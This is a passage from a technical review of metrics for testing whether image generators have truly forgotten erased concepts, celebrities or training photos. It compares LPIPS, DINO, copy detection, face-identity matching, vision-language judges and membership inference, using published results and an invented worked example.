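ESD and Concept Ablation have almost the same LPIPS on the erased celebrities, but the celebrities are still recognisable only in ESD's pictures. RECE has the highest LPIPS because all its pictures are black or noise. CEASE changed the erased celebrities least, yet the vision-language model could name only 3.5% of them.

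LPIPS can also miss damage to the retain set. When Pham and colleagues added context to UCE, LPIPS on the retained celebrities improved slightly, from 0.65 to 0.64, and CLIP-i rose from 62.90 to 66.92. But the likeness score for those celebrities fell from 31.42% to 24.40%.

### DINO features

DINO is trained to give similar embeddings to different crops and altered versions of the same image. Unlike CLIP, it isn't trained on captions, so two different golden retrievers don't get similar embeddings just because they share a caption. The tester computes the cosine similarity exactly as with CLIP, using a similar amount of compute. A high CLIP similarity with a low DINO similarity suggests that the reconstruction model drew the right kind of subject but a different individual, pose or layout.

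DINOv2 also outputs a vector for each patch, so a tester can compare only the patches in the hole. The network mixes information between patches, so these vectors still carry some information from the visible surroundings. DINO isn't a copy detector either, and a small detail such as a name tag may barely affect its whole-image embedding.

Text-to-image papers often use DINO to check that erasure left the rest of the picture unchanged. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses it for artistic styles. For nudity, the paper uses SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The SPM method had the highest SSIM, at 80.69, but a detector still found nudity in 25% of its images, compared with 51% for the original model. Kim and colleagues call the consistency score uninformative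 in such a case, because a model that changes little will always look consistent.

### Copy detection

SSCD can show whether a model still reproduces a particular photo. The tester crops the hidden region from both the reconstruction and the training photo, embeds the two crops with SSCD and computes their cosine similarity. Scoring the whole picture with the real pixels pasted back would be a mistake, because SSCD could match the photo from the visible part alone.

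For diffusion models, researchers often use noise instead of a mask. Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, unlearned six celebrity faces separately. They added noise to each face up to step 250 of the diffusion process, had the model remove it, and compared the result with the original face:

| Method | SSCD similarity to the forgotten face | FID |
|---|---|---|
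| Original model | 0.87 | 30.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the other faces | 0.87 | 19.6 |
| SISS (proposed method) | 0.36 | 25.1 |
| EraseDiff | 0.19 | 117.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 334.3 |

Gradient ascent has the lowest similarity only because it wrecked the model. SISS more than halved the similarity without raising FID. It's still hard to tell whether 0.36 is low enough, because the noisy input reveals a lot about the face and the comparison doesn't include a retrained model. *ReTrack* (2025) and *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) use the same procedure, the second for sequences of 50 deletions.

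SSCD takes no account of image quality, so even a blurry output gets a very low score, as *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) points out. It proposes a normalised score:

SSCD(x₀, x₀ + ρ (x̂ − x₀) / (‖x̂ − x₀‖² + ε))

This compares the original image x₀ with a point on the line from x₀ towards the output x̂. The constant ρ scales the step from x₀ to that point, and ε prevents division by zero. As printed, the step gets shorter as the output moves further from the original, so a wrecked output no longer gets the best score automatically. Reporting ordinary SSCD next to a quality measure is simpler, and the results are easier to compare across papers.

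With text-to-image models, the tester generates several images from the caption of the training image. Alberti and colleagues counted a run as successful only if none of 16 images was a memorised copy and image quality stayed above a threshold. SISS succeeded on nearly 90% of the 45 prompts. A test of only 16 images can miss memorisation, since a model that reproduces the photo in 17% of its outputs would still produce no copies in about one such test in 20. For Stable Diffusion, *ReTrack* reports the average SSCD, which can hide a single copy just as an average CLIP similarity can.

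### Identity matching for faces

If someone asks a developer to forget their face, the main thing to test is whether the model can still draw that person, even in a picture that copies no photo. Face recognition networks such as ArcFace are useful here because they give photos of the same person similar embeddings and photos of different people dissimilar ones. The tester averages the embeddings of several photos of the person, then computes the cosine similarity between this average and the embedding of each output. In a masked test, the mask should cover the whole face, since a visible part could be enough to identify the person.

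In *PIU*, Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues made a face generator forget 50 people, one at a time. Besides CLIP similarity, they report a score called SRK, which finds the known person nearest to each output. A model scores higher when its outputs move away from the forgotten person but still match the retained people.

| Method | Similarity, forgotten person | Similarity, retained people | SRK |
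|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.28 |
| PIU (proposed method) | 0.31 | 0.72 | 88.96 |

WID and PIU scored almost the same on the forgotten person, but WID did much more damage to reconstructions of the retained people. UCE reduced similarity to the forgotten person by 0.19 without improving SRK. In a smaller test, a weaker version of PIU also reduced this similarity, from 0.760 to 0.564, and barely affected the retained people, but SRK was still only 1.6. Most outputs were presumably still closer to the forgotten person than to anyone else, so a drop in similarity isn't enough to show forgetting without a nearest-person check.

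The generator in these tests takes ArcFace embeddings as its input, so an ArcFace score is partly circular. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with a second recogniser, AdaFace. A recogniser's output also means little when the picture is noise with no face in it, so the tester should report how many outputs contain a detectable face. Identity matching takes little computing time, but the tester has to keep photos or embeddings of someone who asked for their data to be deleted.

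### Vision-language models as judges

Asking a vision-language model about a reconstruction is the most direct automatic test of whether a person would recognise its content. The questions can be open, such as "What animal is this?", or can name the target, such as "Is the name tag chipped?" Open questions are safer because naming the target may prompt the model to agree.

The original model's score is needed here too. In the celebrity test by Wu and colleagues, the judge named only 70.6% of the retained celebrities before any erasure, so the 65.9% after erasure with CEASE is a small loss. After erasure with RECE, the judge named 0% of the erased celebrities but couldn't name the retained ones either, so the 0% isn't evidence of precise forgetting.

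As with Henry Cavill, a judge can detect a failure that CLIP-i does not reveal. When Pham and colleagues erased Mario, AGE had a lower CLIP-i than ACE (62.49 against 64.52) but a much higher likeness score (11.03% against 0.28%).

Model judges also make mistakes. Kim and colleagues asked people and GPT-5.2 Thinking to choose the best image from four methods. Both chose the proposed method most often, but people chose it 49.2% of the time and GPT-5.2 chose it 74.0% of the time. A tester should therefore have people check a sample of the model's answers. A model that can name Tom Cruise still needs a reference photo to identify a private individual. Some models refuse to identify people at all, and counting those refusals as forgetting would overstate how much was forgotten.

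Using a judge also takes more computation per image than the other tests. Twenty runs on each of 5,000 images would take 100,000 queries, so a random subset is more practical. The tester should publish the exact question and model version, because changing either can change the score.

### Rebuilding the photo from the filled-in centre

A filling that looks like noise could still carry information about the photo. Li and colleagues checked for this in the experiment where the original MAGE redraws the surroundings from the filled-in centre alone. FID shows the same pattern as CLIP similarity:

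| Model that filled the centre | CLIP, forget set | CLIP, retain set | FID, forget set | FID, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.49 | 0.37 | 29.0 | 36.1 |
| Unlearned | 0.28 | 0.37 | 156.7 | 36.7 |

The drop from 0.49 to 0.28 shows that the original model does worse with the unlearned model's centres than with its own. The stable retain scores show that unlearning didn't damage the centres in general.

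The test doesn't establish Li and colleagues' further conclusion that the noise is uncorrelated with the forgotten images. The original model learned from photos, so it may respond badly to any noisy centre, even one that contains a trace of the image. The FID of 156.7 suggests the rebuilt pictures were badly damaged as a group.

A useful control would be to give the original model a centre of pure random noise. If that also scored 0.28, the unlearned model's centres would be no more useful to the original model than noise, as measured by CLIP. A higher score for the unlearned model's centres would suggest that some information had survived. The result would apply only to these photos and this mask, and only to information that reaches the output. The test requires one extra generation per image and a copy of the original model, which a developer may have to delete.

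### Membership inference

Membership inference is a test of whether a particular image was in a model's training data. For diffusion models, the usual method is to add noise to the image, have the model predict that noise, and treat a small error as a sign that the model was trained on the image. After successful unlearning, the errors on forget images should look like those on similar images the model never trained on.

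Researchers report two main measures of how well a test distinguishes training images from unseen ones. The AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random training image as more likely to be training data than a random unseen image, so 0.5 is chance. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of training images the test correctly flags when it wrongly flags 1% of unseen images. This rate matters more than the AUC for a claim about one person's photo.

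A test of this kind can find traces that the outputs don't show. Alberti and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits plus a picture of a T-shirt, then made it forget the T-shirt. They counted T-shirts among the outputs and also computed the negative log-likelihood of the T-shirt picture, which is higher when the model considers the picture less likely:

| Model | T-shirts among outputs | Negative log-likelihood |
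|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74% | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 0% | 6.17 |
| SISS, λ = 0 | 0.003% | 1.04 |
| SISS, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 8.09 |

With λ = 0, which mostly trains on the remaining images, the model almost stopped generating T-shirts but still assigned the T-shirt picture nearly the same likelihood as before. With λ = 0.5, it overshot the retrained model, a sign of over-forgetting.

Membership inference works much less well on large image generators. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on training and unseen images from the same source. Three methods based on prediction error had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.54 and identified only 1.3% to 1.6% of training images at a 1% false-positive rate.

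Liang and You give two reasons why earlier results looked better. Many tests used small models that had trained on each image hundreds of times, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 made about one pass over roughly 600 million images. Other tests took the unseen images from a different dataset, so a classifier with no access to the diffusion model could tell the two groups apart, catching 90% of training images while wrongly flagging 12% of unseen images. Methods that train a classifier on the diffusion model's internal features did better on matched images but wrongly flagged roughly 10% to 43% of unseen ones.

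Newer methods take less compute and are more accurate on standard benchmarks. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) combines the distance between an image and the model's implied reconstruction of it with a measure of how widely the training images around it are spread. The second signal helps with unseen images that resemble many training images. DIME identified up to three times as many training images as earlier methods at a 1% false-positive rate, and it can work with as few as two queries. It needs access to the model's noise predictions and a set of known training and unseen images to choose the threshold. Do and Alabi tested it on models trained on CIFAR, STL10-U, CelebA and ImageNet, so its accuracy may not carry over to a model trained once on a huge web collection.

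Before using any of these methods on an unlearned model, a tester should confirm that the method detects the forget images in the original model. If it doesn't, a negative result after unlearning isn't evidence that the model has forgotten them.

### Matching claims to tests

As with masked reconstruction, a model that fails on one kind of input may still have the information in its weights. Alberti and colleagues saw this with ordinary prompts when they unlearned images using slightly altered captions. With two of the methods they compared, the forgetting often didn't carry over to the original captions. Testing more kinds of input gives stronger evidence of forgetting, but it still can't prove deletion.

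| Claim | Tests it needs |
|---|---|
| The class is no longer recognisable | CLIP similarity near the floor on held-out photos, a judge or classifier that can't name the class, and stable retain-set scores |
| This image is no longer reproduced | Copy detection on the hidden region over many runs and several masks, with identity matching if it shows a face |
| The model resembles a retrained one | The same tests on several retrained models, image by image, plus membership inference if it works on the original model |
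| The data's influence is gone | Retraining without the data, or a method with a proof of exact deletion; the other tests can only disprove the claim |

As an example, suppose a dog owner asks a developer to remove 200 photos of golden retrievers. Thousands of other retriever photos stay in the training data. The tester runs each model 20 times per photo and also has three retrained models for comparison. All these scores are invented:

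| Test | Original | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CLIP similarity | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Average LPIPS in the hole | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43–0.46 |
| Outputs a judge calls a golden retriever | 97% | 96% | 95–97% |
| Photos copied in at least one run | 61 | 2 | 0 |
| Photos flagged by membership inference at 1% false positives | 4 | 2 | 1–3 |

The model can still draw golden retrievers, which is fine because the owner's request didn't cover the breed. Its averages also match those of the retrained models. But it still copies two of the 200 photos, and none of the retrained models copies any. If a person confirms that the two copies are real, the developer can't claim to have met the request. The membership test can't show whether the model forgot the photos, because it flagged only four even in the original model, and chance alone would produce about two.
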